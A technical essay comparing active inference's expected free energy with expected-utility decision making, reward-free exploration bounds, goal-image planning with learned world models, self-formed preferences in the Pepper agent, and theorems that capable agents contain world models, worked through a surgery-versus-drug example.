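Risk is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. If Q now stands for the predictions under a plan and C for the preference distribution, then:

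risk = sum over outcomes of Q(outcome) × ln [Q(outcome) / C(outcome)]

Risk is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. This differs from the everyday meaning of the word, since a plan with a guaranteed but mediocre result can have a higher risk than a gamble.

Ambiguity measures how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the true state. It is calculated as entropy, −sum of p × ln p, which is 0 when one result is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. In a grid world from *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), an agent gets an informative observation only at a food source, so ambiguity is at its maximum everywhere else. The scan in the treatment example has an ambiguity of 0.61 rather than 0 because it gives the wrong result 30% of the time for both responders and non-responders.

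Novelty is the amount the agent expects to learn about its own world model. Suppose the surgeon is new, and the hospital thinks her success rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. The predicted chance of success is still 0.7, but one operation will provide evidence about her rate, on average 0.10 in the units used here. The agent subtracts this amount from surgery's score, which makes surgery more attractive. Torresan and colleagues count the agent's uncertainty about what its actions do separately from its uncertainty about what its observations mean.

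### Surgery or the drug

Suppose the preference distribution is 0.5 for full recovery, 0.4 for partial recovery and 0.1 for no recovery. If the outcome is plain to see and the world model is certain, ambiguity and novelty are both zero, and only risk matters:

risk(surgery) = 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.1) ≈ 0.57

risk(drug) = 1 × ln(1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.92

The agent therefore recommends surgery. But we could also treat the logarithm of each preference probability as a utility and choose the treatment with the higher expected value. This is 0.7 × ln 0.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.1, or about −1.18, for surgery and ln 0.4, or about −0.92, for the drug, so we would choose the drug. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the utility of partial recovery is about 0.86, well above the threshold of 0.7.

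The two methods disagree because risk contains an extra term. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so:

risk = sum of Q × ln Q − sum of Q × ln C = −(entropy of the predicted outcomes) − (expected log preference)

The drug's outcome is certain, so its entropy is 0. The entropy of surgery's outcomes is 0.61, which lowers surgery's score from 1.18 to 0.57 and puts it ahead of the drug. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, describe this preference for entropy as keeping options open. That description fits an agent that can later choose among the possible outcomes, but the patient can't choose whether the operation worked.

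The preference for entropy has an odder consequence. Suppose the patient can also let a coin decide between the treatments:

| Plan | Full, partial, no recovery | Expected log preference | Entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.7, 0, 0.3 | −1.18 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Drug | 0, 1, 0 | −0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Coin toss | 0.35, 0.5, 0.15 | −1.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The coin toss has by far the lowest risk because it nearly reproduces the preference distribution. No agent that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition could prefer the coin toss to both treatments. If surgery is at least as good as the drug, independence implies surgery is also at least as good as any mixture of the two. So no utility function over the three outcomes can reproduce the ranking by risk.

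A preference for the coin makes more sense if we read the preference distribution literally, as the proportions in which outcomes should occur. Da Costa and colleagues describe active inference agents as keeping their states distributed according to a target. An animal that must divide its time between eating, resting and watching for predators may have a goal like this, but a patient who will be treated only once presumably doesn't want a 10% chance of not recovering.

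### Four kinds of preference distribution in a small maze

Torresan and colleagues tested how the choice of preference distribution affects what agents do and learn. Their agents had to get from the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid to the bottom right corner. They could see which square they were on, but had to learn what each of the four possible moves did. Each episode had five time steps, which allowed four moves and therefore 256 possible plans. Only six plans reach the goal, each with two moves down and two to the right in some order.

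The researchers varied how concentrated the preference distribution was and whether it changed over time. A "hard" distribution put nearly all its probability on one square, while a "soft" one spread it over several squares according to their distance from the goal. Some agents had a different distribution for each time step, which gave them a path of intermediate goals, while others used a distribution centred on the final corner throughout. They trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

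Agents with hard preferences and agents with soft preferences both learned faster when they had intermediate goals. With intermediate goals, all ten agents with hard preferences reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft preferences took longer, and some still missed the corner occasionally after episode 17. Without intermediate goals, the success rate of both kinds of agent dropped sharply around episode 50. After that, at least 60% of them reached the corner in most episodes.

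Among the agents without intermediate goals, those with soft preferences did slightly better, at 15% against 14.2%. These percentages appear to be shares of all time steps. If so, the maximum is 20%, because an agent can be in the corner only on the last of the five steps. The two figures then correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes. With ten agents of each kind, the difference may be due to chance.

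The agents with intermediate goals succeeded but learned less about the maze, because they settled on one path and rarely found out what other moves did. The agents without intermediate goals discovered all six paths. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this might make the agents without intermediate goals more robust if something blocked a path, but they didn't test it. The comparison is also a little unfair to these agents, because the researchers had already solved the maze for the others by writing down a path.

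More surprisingly, agents without intermediate goals often scored failing plans better than successful ones, because of the entropy term. Suppose the goal square has a preference probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. (These numbers are my own illustration, not the experiment's.) If the agent is certain it will land on the goal, the risk is 0.08. If it is certain it will land on a particular wrong square, the risk is 4.61. If it has no idea and gives each square a probability of 1/9, the risk is 1.91.

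A familiar successful plan passes through three wrong squares before it reaches the goal, so its total risk is about 13.9. A plan whose steps are all completely unpredictable has a total risk of about 7.6, which is better because lower risk is preferred. Expected log preference instead ranks the successful plan higher, at −13.9 compared with −16.4 for the unpredictable one. As in the treatment example, an agent that minimizes risk prefers the option whose outcome is harder to predict.

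The agents still succeeded most of the time for two reasons. Because they kept no record of their own actions, they also weighed how well each plan explained their observations, which counted against unfamiliar plans. They also chose the action with the most total support across all plans instead of following the single best plan. When neither was enough, the agents made wrong moves, and Torresan and colleagues attribute the drops in performance to these mistakes. They add that the mistakes are useful, because an agent that tries an unfamiliar plan learns where it leads.

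### A utility function under another name?

An obvious objection to "control without cost functions" is that the preference distribution is itself a utility function. Given utilities u for a finite number of outcomes, we can always define a preference distribution:

C(outcome) = exp(β × u(outcome)) / (sum of exp(β × u) over all outcomes)

Here β is a positive number that determines how strongly the distribution favours better outcomes. With utilities of 1, 0.86 and 0 and a β of 1.61, the formula gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the distribution in the treatment example. Taking logarithms converts any preference distribution without zeros back into utilities. The 2012 proposal describes reward and cost functions as absorbed into prior beliefs about how states change and where they end up, so the costs seem to remain as part of those beliefs.

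Torresan and colleagues largely accept this objection. They write that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function" in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. Reward designers face the same choices about whether to make goals hard or soft and whether to provide intermediate ones. Many larger active inference systems take the reward from a standard reinforcement learning problem and make a high reward the preferred observation, instead of using a separately designed preference distribution.

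A defender can reply that the agent minimises risk rather than maximising expected log preference, which would be the same as maximising expected utility. The coin toss shows that no utility function over outcomes would produce the same choices as minimising risk. The size of β also matters. Multiplying every utility by 4 doesn't change the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility, but in active inference it would raise the effective β from 1.61 to 6.4 and change the recommendation from surgery to the drug. The recommendation changes at a β of about 3.8, where the preference distribution is roughly 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01.

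Da Costa and colleagues show that reward maximisation is a limiting case of active inference. As β grows without limit, the preference distribution concentrates on the states with the highest reward, and the plan with the lowest expected free energy is also one with the highest expected reward. Entropy then only breaks ties between equally rewarding plans. Setting the preference probability of full recovery to exactly 1, instead of taking the limit, would give both treatments infinite risk, because both can lead to an outcome with a preference probability of 0. The agent then couldn't compare them.

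Even in the limit, the standard method finds reward-maximising actions only when the agent plans one step ahead, because its plans are fixed sequences of actions. Suppose a perfect test could show whether surgery will work. The best policy is to take the test, operate on responders and give everyone else the drug, which has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.86, or 0.96. But an agent that can consider only "test, then surgery" and "test, then drug" would expect at most 0.86 and assign the test no value for choosing a treatment.

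A newer version called sophisticated inference fixes this by working out what the agent would do after each possible result. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the same limit, it maximises expected reward over any finite number of steps. It then matches backward induction, the standard method of solving the last decision first and working back to the present. The proofs assume that the agent knows how the world works and what is rewarding, and that it infers hidden states exactly. In practice, sophisticated inference generally uses approximations, so it may miss the best plan.

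Maximising reward may also be the wrong standard. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open even in experiments about collecting rewards. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out reward maximisation, since exploring now often leads to more reward later. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active inference often does about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks, but this doesn't settle whether a preference distribution is just a utility function in another form, since both methods could do well either way.

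I think the objection is right about the input, because someone still has to decide how strongly the agent should favour full recovery over partial recovery, and probabilities are just another way to express that. But I think it is wrong about the scoring rule, because active inference's rule adds a preference for unpredictable outcomes whether or not the designer wants one.

### Does free energy explain curiosity?

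Proponents defend the extra terms by saying they make the agent seek information. Reinforcement learning researchers often add an exploration bonus to the reward, with little justification except that it works. In active inference, the drive to explore is supposed to follow from the free-energy principle itself.

To see where it comes from, we can write expected free energy in another way. If the preferences are about observations, *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) shows that risk plus ambiguity equals:

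G(plan) = −(expected log preference) − (expected information gain about the state)

In the treatment example, the patient learns the outcome by living through it, so the expected information gain is the entropy of the predicted outcomes, which is 0.61 for surgery and 0 for the drug. The agent recommends surgery because it would learn more from the result. In ordinary decision theory, the value of information is the expected improvement in a later choice. That value is zero here because the agent has no later choice to make.

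Millidge and colleagues dispute that this information-seeking term follows from minimising free energy. The usual argument is that an agent which minimises free energy must expect to keep doing so, and should therefore choose the plan with the lowest expected free energy. This assumes that expected free energy is the only way to extend free energy into the future. Millidge and colleagues propose the free energy of the future, which they consider a more natural extension. It uses the beliefs the agent will hold after each future observation, whereas expected free energy uses the beliefs held before that observation.

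This small change reverses the effect on exploration. When Millidge and colleagues split the free energy of the future into a term for preferences and a term for information, the information gain counts against a plan. An agent that minimises this quantity tries to reach its goals while learning as little as possible. They also show that:

expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain

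Expected free energy therefore includes curiosity "by construction". In the treatment example, if the agent's beliefs after seeing the outcome are exact, the free energy of the future is minus the expected log preference. It is 1.18 for surgery and 0.92 for the drug, so the agent chooses the drug, which has the lower score. Subtracting the information gain of 0.61 from surgery's score lowers it to 0.57, so the agent again chooses surgery.

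Millidge and colleagues propose an alternative to expected free energy, though they don't conclude that researchers should stop using it. The alternative, the free energy of the expected future, is the divergence between everything the agent predicts (observations and hidden states together) and everything it desires. This definition gives it a simpler justification than expected free energy, but only for someone who already agrees that the aim is to match a distribution. It also rewards information gain, and an agent can use it for perception as well as planning. For the treatments, it gives the same scores as risk, 0.57 and 0.92. Millidge and colleagues leave open which quantity, if any, the free-energy principle requires.

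*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) derives expected free energy from ordinary variational free energy. It adds "epistemic priors" to the agent's model, which give informative actions and states a higher prior probability. Minimising variational free energy in this modified model then minimises expected free energy. The mathematical connection is real, but the curiosity comes from the priors the designer added, not from variational free energy itself. The 2012 proposal put costs into the prior beliefs in much the same way.

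*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model whose preferences are exponentiated rewards, as in the formula with β, and adds entropy terms one group at a time, which makes it easier to see what each part contributes. With only a correction that stops the agent from counting on luck, planning is the same as maximising expected reward. Adding the entropy of the predicted states gives planning by risk, and adding terms for observations gives full expected free energy. On this account, active inference is distinctive entirely because of the entropy terms, not because it writes the goal as a distribution.

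The resulting planners were compared in three grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes in each. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to avoid hidden holes and can switch on a scan mode that makes all later observations nearly exact. In RockSample, it can check three rocks from a distance, collect the ones it thinks are good, or leave for a fixed reward. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among pits and a monster, and a scan improves only one observation.

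| Planner | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Full expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The effect of the novelty term is clearest in RockSample. A rock is as likely to be bad as good, and collecting one without checking has a negative expected reward, so the planner based on expected reward and the one based on risk both went straight to the exit every time. The planner with the full score checked the rocks first and collected 98.7% of the good ones. An earlier active inference method without a novelty term did as well as the full planner in Frozen Lake, but it never checked a rock in RockSample and succeeded in only 5.0% of Wumpus World episodes.

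An expected-utility planner would also check the rocks if it worked out its best response to each possible reading, so these results don't show that agents need a separate term for information. All of these agents treated their current beliefs about the rocks as fixed while planning. The one that maximised expected reward therefore didn't check the rocks, because its plans couldn't account for a good reading making a rock worth collecting. The novelty term is a substitute for working out a response to each reading. It takes much less computation, but it is less accurate and would reward even a reading about a rock that the agent could never reach.

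### Control as inference and fully probabilistic design

Like active inference, control as inference turns planning into a problem about probabilities. The designer keeps the reward and adds a yes-or-no variable to the model for whether things went optimally. A higher reward makes a "yes" more probable. The agent assumes the answer is yes and infers which actions it probably took.

Suppose the probability of a yes is 0.5 after full recovery, 0.4 after partial recovery and 0.1 after no recovery. The overall probability of a yes is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.38, for surgery and 0.40 for the drug. If the two treatments were equally probable at the start, the drug is slightly more probable given a yes. But assuming a yes makes the agent too optimistic about surgery. It raises the chance that surgery led to full recovery to 0.35 / 0.38, or 92%, although the operation works only 70% of the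 time. If we lowered the figure for partial recovery from 0.4 to 0.37, the agent would choose surgery, while expected reward would still favour the drug. Nuijten and colleagues' correction for luck is meant to prevent this optimism.

Fully probabilistic design, which the control theorist Miroslav Kárný introduced in the 1990s, is closer to choosing by risk. The designer writes down an ideal joint distribution over the system's behaviour, covering both actions and their results. The best decision rule is the one that makes the actual distribution diverge least from the ideal. The designer can therefore express a dislike of certain actions, such as expensive ones, in the same terms as a dislike of certain outcomes.

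If the ideal in the treatment example gives each treatment a probability of 0.5 and keeps the outcome preferences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the best rule under fully probabilistic design is to choose surgery with probability 0.59. An active inference agent would give surgery the same probability, since exp(−0.57) and exp(−0.92) are in the ratio 0.59 to 0.41, but would then usually pick surgery because it is the more probable plan. An agent following fully probabilistic design would actually randomise, which makes it clear that the aim is to get the right mixture of outcomes. The language of goals and preferences in active inference tends to obscure this aim.

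### Where the preference distribution comes from

If someone asked the patient how often she would like to recover fully, she would say "always". That answer gives a preference distribution of 1, 0 and 0, which can't rank the two treatments. A standard gamble could show that partial recovery has a utility of 0.86 for her, but the formula for the preference distribution also depends on β, which the gamble doesn't measure.

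In principle, a doctor could find β by offering a patient coin tosses between treatments. An agent that ranks plans by risk always prefers a coin toss between two equally good plans to either plan alone, as long as their predicted outcomes differ. If the patient finds two such treatments equally good and doesn't care whether a coin decides between them, no finite β describes her preferences. Many patients would probably say they don't care, and expected utility would then be a better guide for them than risk.

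The designer of an artificial agent can choose any preference distribution. As Torresan and colleagues note, active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do, apart from some versions that form preferences from their own experience. The designer therefore has to decide how the outcomes compare and how much expected log preference the agent should give up for a more varied result. A reward function would require only the first decision.

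## What can a world model learned without rewards be used for?

A designer who doesn't yet know how to value the outcomes can still let an agent learn what its actions lead to. In the treatment example, a hospital could compile the table from past operations before meeting the violinist or the retired man, and use it for either of them once they say how much they would mind a partial recovery. In larger problems, the agent may have to gather the data itself, without knowing which parts of the world will matter for its eventual goal.

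### Exploring before anyone sets a goal

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a precise problem. An agent acts in a world with S states and A actions, in episodes of H steps. At each step it picks an action and sees the next state, but gets no reward. After K episodes it can gather no more data and is given a reward function, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every combination of state, action and step. The agent must then find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

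The same data is guaranteed, with high probability, to be good enough for every reward function at once, including those an opponent designs to be as difficult as possible.

The treatment example shows why one model can work for every patient. Suppose the hospital estimates the success rate of surgery at 0.72 when it is really 0.7. For any utilities between 0 and 1, the expected utility of surgery is then wrong by at most 0.02. A patient with a u of 0.71 would choose surgery even though the drug is better, and lose 0.01 in expected utility. No patient can lose more than 0.02, whatever their utilities. Errors add up over many steps, so longer problems need more accurate estimates.

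The hard part is getting data about states that are difficult to reach. Random actions can take exponentially long to get to a far corner of the world, so Jin and colleagues have the agent practise:

1. For each state and step, the agent pretends that being in that state at that step is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. It uses an existing learning method to find policies that get there.
2. It runs policies picked at random from this collection and records what happens.
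3. It estimates the probability of each next state from the records.
4. When the real reward function arrives, an ordinary planner computes a policy from these estimates.

The agent can ignore some states. In a toy example in the paper, even the best policy for reaching a certain state succeeds only once in a million attempts. Such a state can hardly affect the expected total reward, because no reward is larger than 1. A patient who considers a one-in-a-million chance of death infinitely bad would reject this argument, so the guarantee isn't entirely neutral about what people may want.

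### The price of not knowing the goal

Jin and colleagues showed that about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough, ignoring logarithms and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. They also proved that any method needs at least about H²S²A/ε². When the reward function is known in advance, the corresponding figure is H²SA/ε². Doubling the number of states therefore quadruples the data needed when the reward function is unknown, but only doubles it when the reward function is known. Doubling the number of actions doubles the data in both cases.

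Intuitively, the extra factor of S arises because an agent that must prepare for any reward function needs to know the probability of every possible next state after each action. If it knew the reward function, it would need only one number per action, the average value of the next state.

Later papers reduced the dependence on H. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) replaced the practice tasks with a simpler method that directly reduces the uncertainty about the value of every policy, and Ménard and colleagues improved the rate to H³S²A/ε². *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proved that this rate is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, if the probabilities of the next states can differ from step to step.

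An agent can sometimes avoid the extra factor of S if it knows the reward function will come from a limited list. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) achieves a leading term of H³SA/ε² in this case, which is as good as for a single known reward function. But the terms theorists usually ignore can be very large. The table applies the published formulas to a small world with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, where ε is 0.1, or 1% of the largest possible total reward.

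| Method | Reward function | Leading term | Further term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Anything | 10¹² | 10¹⁷ |
| *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* | Anything | 10¹¹ | |
| Ménard and colleagues | Anything | 10¹⁰ | |
| *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration* | From a list | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ |
| Ridel and Cohen | From a list | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ |

These figures omit constants and logarithms, so they are only rough. Ridel and Cohen reduced the further term by a factor of a billion, but their method needs about as many episodes as Ménard and colleagues' method needs for arbitrary rewards. In this world, knowing the list starts to help when ε is below 0.1, and the full hundredfold saving requires an ε of about 0.001.

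Ten billion episodes is impractical for learning a world with 100 states, but the bounds describe the worst case, where nothing the agent learns about one state helps with another. *Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2023) assumes that the world can be described as a weighted mixture of d known models. The data needed then grows with d²H²/ε², regardless of the number of states. A robot with a camera sees far more distinct images than any table could list, so it also needs some assumed structure. This is usually a neural network, which doesn't come with such a guarantee.

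A world model learned without rewards works only with reward functions that depend on the states somebody chose to record. If the hospital recorded only how well patients recovered, its data can't help a patient who mostly cares about pain. So the designer can choose the goal later, but has to guess early what it might depend on.

### Exploring where models disagree

An agent that learns from images can't turn every state into a practice task. Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) instead rewards the agent for reaching situations where its models disagree. The agent trains several models on the same data to predict what would follow from an action, then plans to reach the situations where their predictions differ most. Training on the data it collects there reduces the disagreement and therefore the reward, so the agent moves on to other situations.

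The new surgeon's success rate, for example, could be 0.9 or 0.5. If two of the agent's models predict 0.9 and two predict 0.5 before she has operated on anyone, the variance of their predictions is 0.04. If her rate is really 0.9, all four predict about 0.9 after a few hundred operations, and the variance is close to 0. The result of the next operation is still uncertain, but the agent would learn almost nothing from it. An agent that rewarded itself for being surprised would keep watching her, just as it might keep watching a television that shows random noise. Rewarding disagreement between the models avoids this problem, as long as they aren't all wrong in the same way.

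In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) trained an agent's world model without rewards, using the disagreement among several image encoders. They also used disagreement during planning to estimate how much the agent would learn about its own model, and found that five models were enough.

These methods postpone the utility function because neither disagreement between models nor the practice tasks of Jin and colleagues represent anyone's preferences, and the agent can discard both once it has a real goal. However, the methods treat everything that happens during exploration as equally acceptable. That is fine in a simulator, but a hospital can't let a program try out operations to see where its models disagree. The hospital has to limit what the program may try, so it needs some idea of which outcomes are bad before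 exploration starts.

### Planning towards a picture

An agent can avoid the drawbacks of exploration by learning from recordings. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that Meta trained on over a million hours of internet video to predict hidden parts of a video. The model predicted an embedding, a long list of numbers that describes the hidden part more abstractly, rather than every pixel. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant. Meta's model reached 77.3% accuracy on a test of recognising movements in videos.

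Internet videos don't include the motor commands that caused what they show. The researchers therefore trained a second model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. This training used no rewards or task descriptions. They then used the model to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories, without further training for these tasks. They specified each goal with an image of the desired result.

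To plan towards a goal image, an agent generally converts the current camera image and the goal image into embeddings. It considers many short sequences of movements and predicts the embedding each would lead to. It picks the sequence whose predicted embedding is closest to the goal's, makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again. If the goal's embedding were just (4, 1), and two sequences led to (3, 1) and (1, 1), the distances would be 1 and 3, so the agent would start on the first sequence.

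This agent tries to minimize its distance to the goal, so it has a utility function after all. The person who supplied the picture chose only the best outcome, and the encoder's training determined how all the others compare. In the treatment example, the picture would show a full recovery. If the encoder put no recovery at a distance of 1 and partial recovery at 0.4, surgery would have an average distance of 0.3 and the agent would choose it. If partial recovery were at 0.2, the agent would choose the drug. The picture is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which distance is right for the patient. A model that predicts only one future for each plan would have a more basic problem, since it couldn't represent the 30% chance that surgery fails.

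A goal picture also leaves out side effects. If the robot knocks a glass off the table outside the camera's view, it is still just as close to its goal. If the glass is in view, the damage counts only as much as it changes the embedding, which may have little to do with how much the owner minds. The picture also doesn't show how the robot should reach the goal, such as whether it should keep a full cup upright while moving it. And it includes details that nobody meant as part of the goal. If a towel happened to be on the table when someone took the picture, the robot might put it back there.

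Someone who could read the world model might state the goal using the model's variables instead. *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents* (Da Costa, 2024) proposes building world models from simple parts so that people can read them. A model of a pool table, for example, would have one equation for a ball rolling freely, others for a ball bouncing off each wall, and a variable that indicates which equation applies. A person could then refer to the ball's position directly, without using a picture. The paper is a short proposal without experiments, and it leaves open whether the approach works for large problems.

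### An agent that forms its own preferences

Sajid and colleagues asked what an agent does if no one ever gives it a goal. Their method, Pepper, extends an active inference agent so that it can build a preference distribution from its own experience.

The agent first learns a world model, which the researchers then freeze so that only the agent's preferences can change. The model sorts what the agent encounters into categories. Each category starts with a count of 1, so the agent initially prefers them all equally. The agent then acts for one episode, choosing plans by expected free energy, which is active inference's combined score for preferences and information. After the episode, it raises each category's count in proportion to how often that category occurred, and it starts the next episode with the new counts.

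The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible preference distributions. On average, the preference for a category is its count divided by the total. Suppose there are three places, and the agent spends eight steps in the first, two in the second and none in the third. With a learning rate of 1, the counts go from 1, 1 and 1 to 9, 3 and 1, and the average preferences become 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. A step in the first place now scores ln 9, or about 2.2, better than a step in the third. The agent will visit the third place only if it expects to learn enough there to make up the difference. (Pepper actually draws its preferences at random from the Dirichlet distribution, so they vary a lot at first and settle down as the counts grow.)

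One version of Pepper counts the states in the agent's world model, and the other counts the reward signals the agent receives. The second version differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because the agent treats rewards as observations, so a high reward is no better than a low one unless it occurs more often.

The first tests of Pepper used FrozenLake, a grid of ice with holes and a goal, with the usual rewards removed and a sub-goal tile added. Ten agents each had 50 episodes of 50 steps. In some tests the map stayed the same, and in others it changed every 40, 20 or 10 steps, or at every step.

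When the map stayed the same, agents with state preferences settled in a small patch of the lake and became increasingly confident that they preferred it. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they stopped exploring again. They had formed preferences for two locations and went straight to one or the other, depending on where they started.

The researchers measured exploration by comparing an agent's paths in different episodes, using the largest distance from any point on one path to the nearest point on another. This makes the comparison with the unchanging map a little unfair, because agents on that map always started in the same place. Agents on the other maps started somewhere new each time, which would make their paths differ even if they explored no more. The drop in exploration between the map that changed every 20 steps and the one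 that changed at every step doesn't have this problem.

Agents with reward preferences mostly came to prefer ordinary ice, because it covered most of the map, but some preferred the sub-goal. How often the map changed had no clear effect on their preferences.

The second environment, TileWorld, was a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and red and green floor tiles. Three agents saw it as 32-by-32-pixel images and received a signal of 1 on red tiles and 2 on green ones. With either version of Pepper, they developed a strong preference for looking at the grey walls, and an agent that started next to a wall would stay there. The researchers attribute this partly to how quickly preferences for walls built up and partly to how few different states the room offered.

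### Are these preferences more than habits?

An ordinary habit ties an action to a situation, like turning left at the corner on the way home. Pepper's preferences are more flexible because they concern where the agent ends up, so it can plan a new route from a new starting point. The agents in the fastest-changing version of FrozenLake did this when they headed for one of their two locations.

The agent's preferences, however, are a matter of habit. If it had spent its first episodes in a different patch of ice, it would have preferred that one, and nothing in the method could show that either patch was better. Sajid and colleagues partly accept this. They compare such preferences with kleptomania, in which a person's preferences and habits can conflict with their goals. They also tested agents that forgot everything older than five episodes. These agents replaced old preferences with new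 ones and explored more consistently, so an agent's preferences also depend on how much it remembers.

In the treatment example, a patient who has lived with a partial recovery for years would come to prefer it under Pepper, just because it is familiar. Real patients do adapt to their condition, but most would still distinguish between getting used to something and wanting it, which Pepper cannot do.

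It is therefore hard to see how people could use Pepper for their own purposes, and Sajid and colleagues don't claim that they can. They write that giving up the reward function removes the designer's only clear way to control the agent or define its task. They consider Pepper inappropriate for autonomous vehicles, for example, unless someone supervises which preferences the agent forms. Designers still influence the agent by choosing the categories it can have preferences about, its learning rate and where it starts, but the effects of these choices on its goals are hard to predict. In the TileWorld experiment, the agent ended up staring at walls, which the researchers don't seem to have intended.

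### Do capable agents need a world model?

All these agents have a world model because their designers gave them one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned a world model, whatever its design. This holds even if the agent learns to act directly from experience without an explicit model, as many successful systems do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require such a model.

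The agent receives a goal, such as reaching certain states in a certain order. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves every goal with at least 90% of the highest possible probability. This holds for goals of up to n steps, where each step is a sub-goal that may take many actions. The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states and that its probabilities don't change over time. It also assumes that the agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose at random.

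The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an action works 70% of the time. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can move left first and then succeed at most k times in 100 tries of the action, or move right first and then succeed more than k times in 100 tries. A capable agent picks the more likely option, so it goes right if k is 50 and left if k is 90. By varying k, we find that it switches at about 70, and we can infer that the action works about 70% of the time. This is much like a standard gamble, except that the switching point reveals a belief instead of a utility.

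If P is the true probability of some result and P′ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that:

|P′ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

When P is 0.7 and n is 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and at most 0.092 for one with a δ of 0.5. Even a rather unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is still 101, the error for a perfect agent could be as large as 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so a very capable agent could still badly misjudge how likely a rare accident is.

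Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that only care about the next step. Such an agent can behave optimally without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities. To choose surgery over the drug, it only needs to know that surgery is more likely to succeed, not how likely either is to succeed.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

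*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes several of the assumptions. Its agents may choose at random and only need to do well on average over a set of test goals. They may also see only part of the state of the world, in which case they need a memory as well as a model. Suppose a surgeon has three scans for each patient. One patient's scans were negative, negative and positive, so the probability that she is a responder is 0.3. Another's were all positive, so the probability is 0.93. A program that remembers only the last scan can't distinguish between the two patients, so it must give both the same answer and do badly on at least one. Nayebi's theorem gives a minimum average loss for any agent that forgets such differences.

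When the agent can't see the full state, its bets for or against an event aren't enough to recover its probabilities, because it would bet the same way on an event with a probability of 0.7 as on one with a probability of 0.9. Nayebi therefore has it choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05. If the agent falls short of the best choice by 1% on average, the limit rises to 0.15.

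These theorems are about information in the agent's behaviour, and as Richens and colleagues point out, they don't show that the agent uses a model to plan. To apply them, we also need to know the agent's goal. We can work out what to do from a world model and a goal, or work out an agent's world model from its goal and what it does. But we can't work out the goal from the world model alone.

Even a perfect world model can't serve every goal that someone might state later. Nayebi proves that the probabilities of each action's outcomes generally don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a drug and an operation each work for half of all patients. The same half may respond to both, or every patient may respond to exactly one. If each patient receives only one treatment, the hospital's records look the same either way. A patient who would mind a failed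 operation much more if the drug would have cured her needs to know which is true, but the hospital can't learn this from its records.

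## How should someone choose while unsure what they want?

A patient who has never lived with a partial recovery may not know u, her utility for partial recovery. Standard decision theory lets her change her probabilities when she learns something, but Cyert and DeGroot (1987) point out in *Adaptive Utility* that it makes no provision for changing her utilities. Their alternative, first proposed in 1975, treats her utility function as uncertain too. She starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the utility functions she might turn out to have, and updates it by Bayes' rule as she gains experience.

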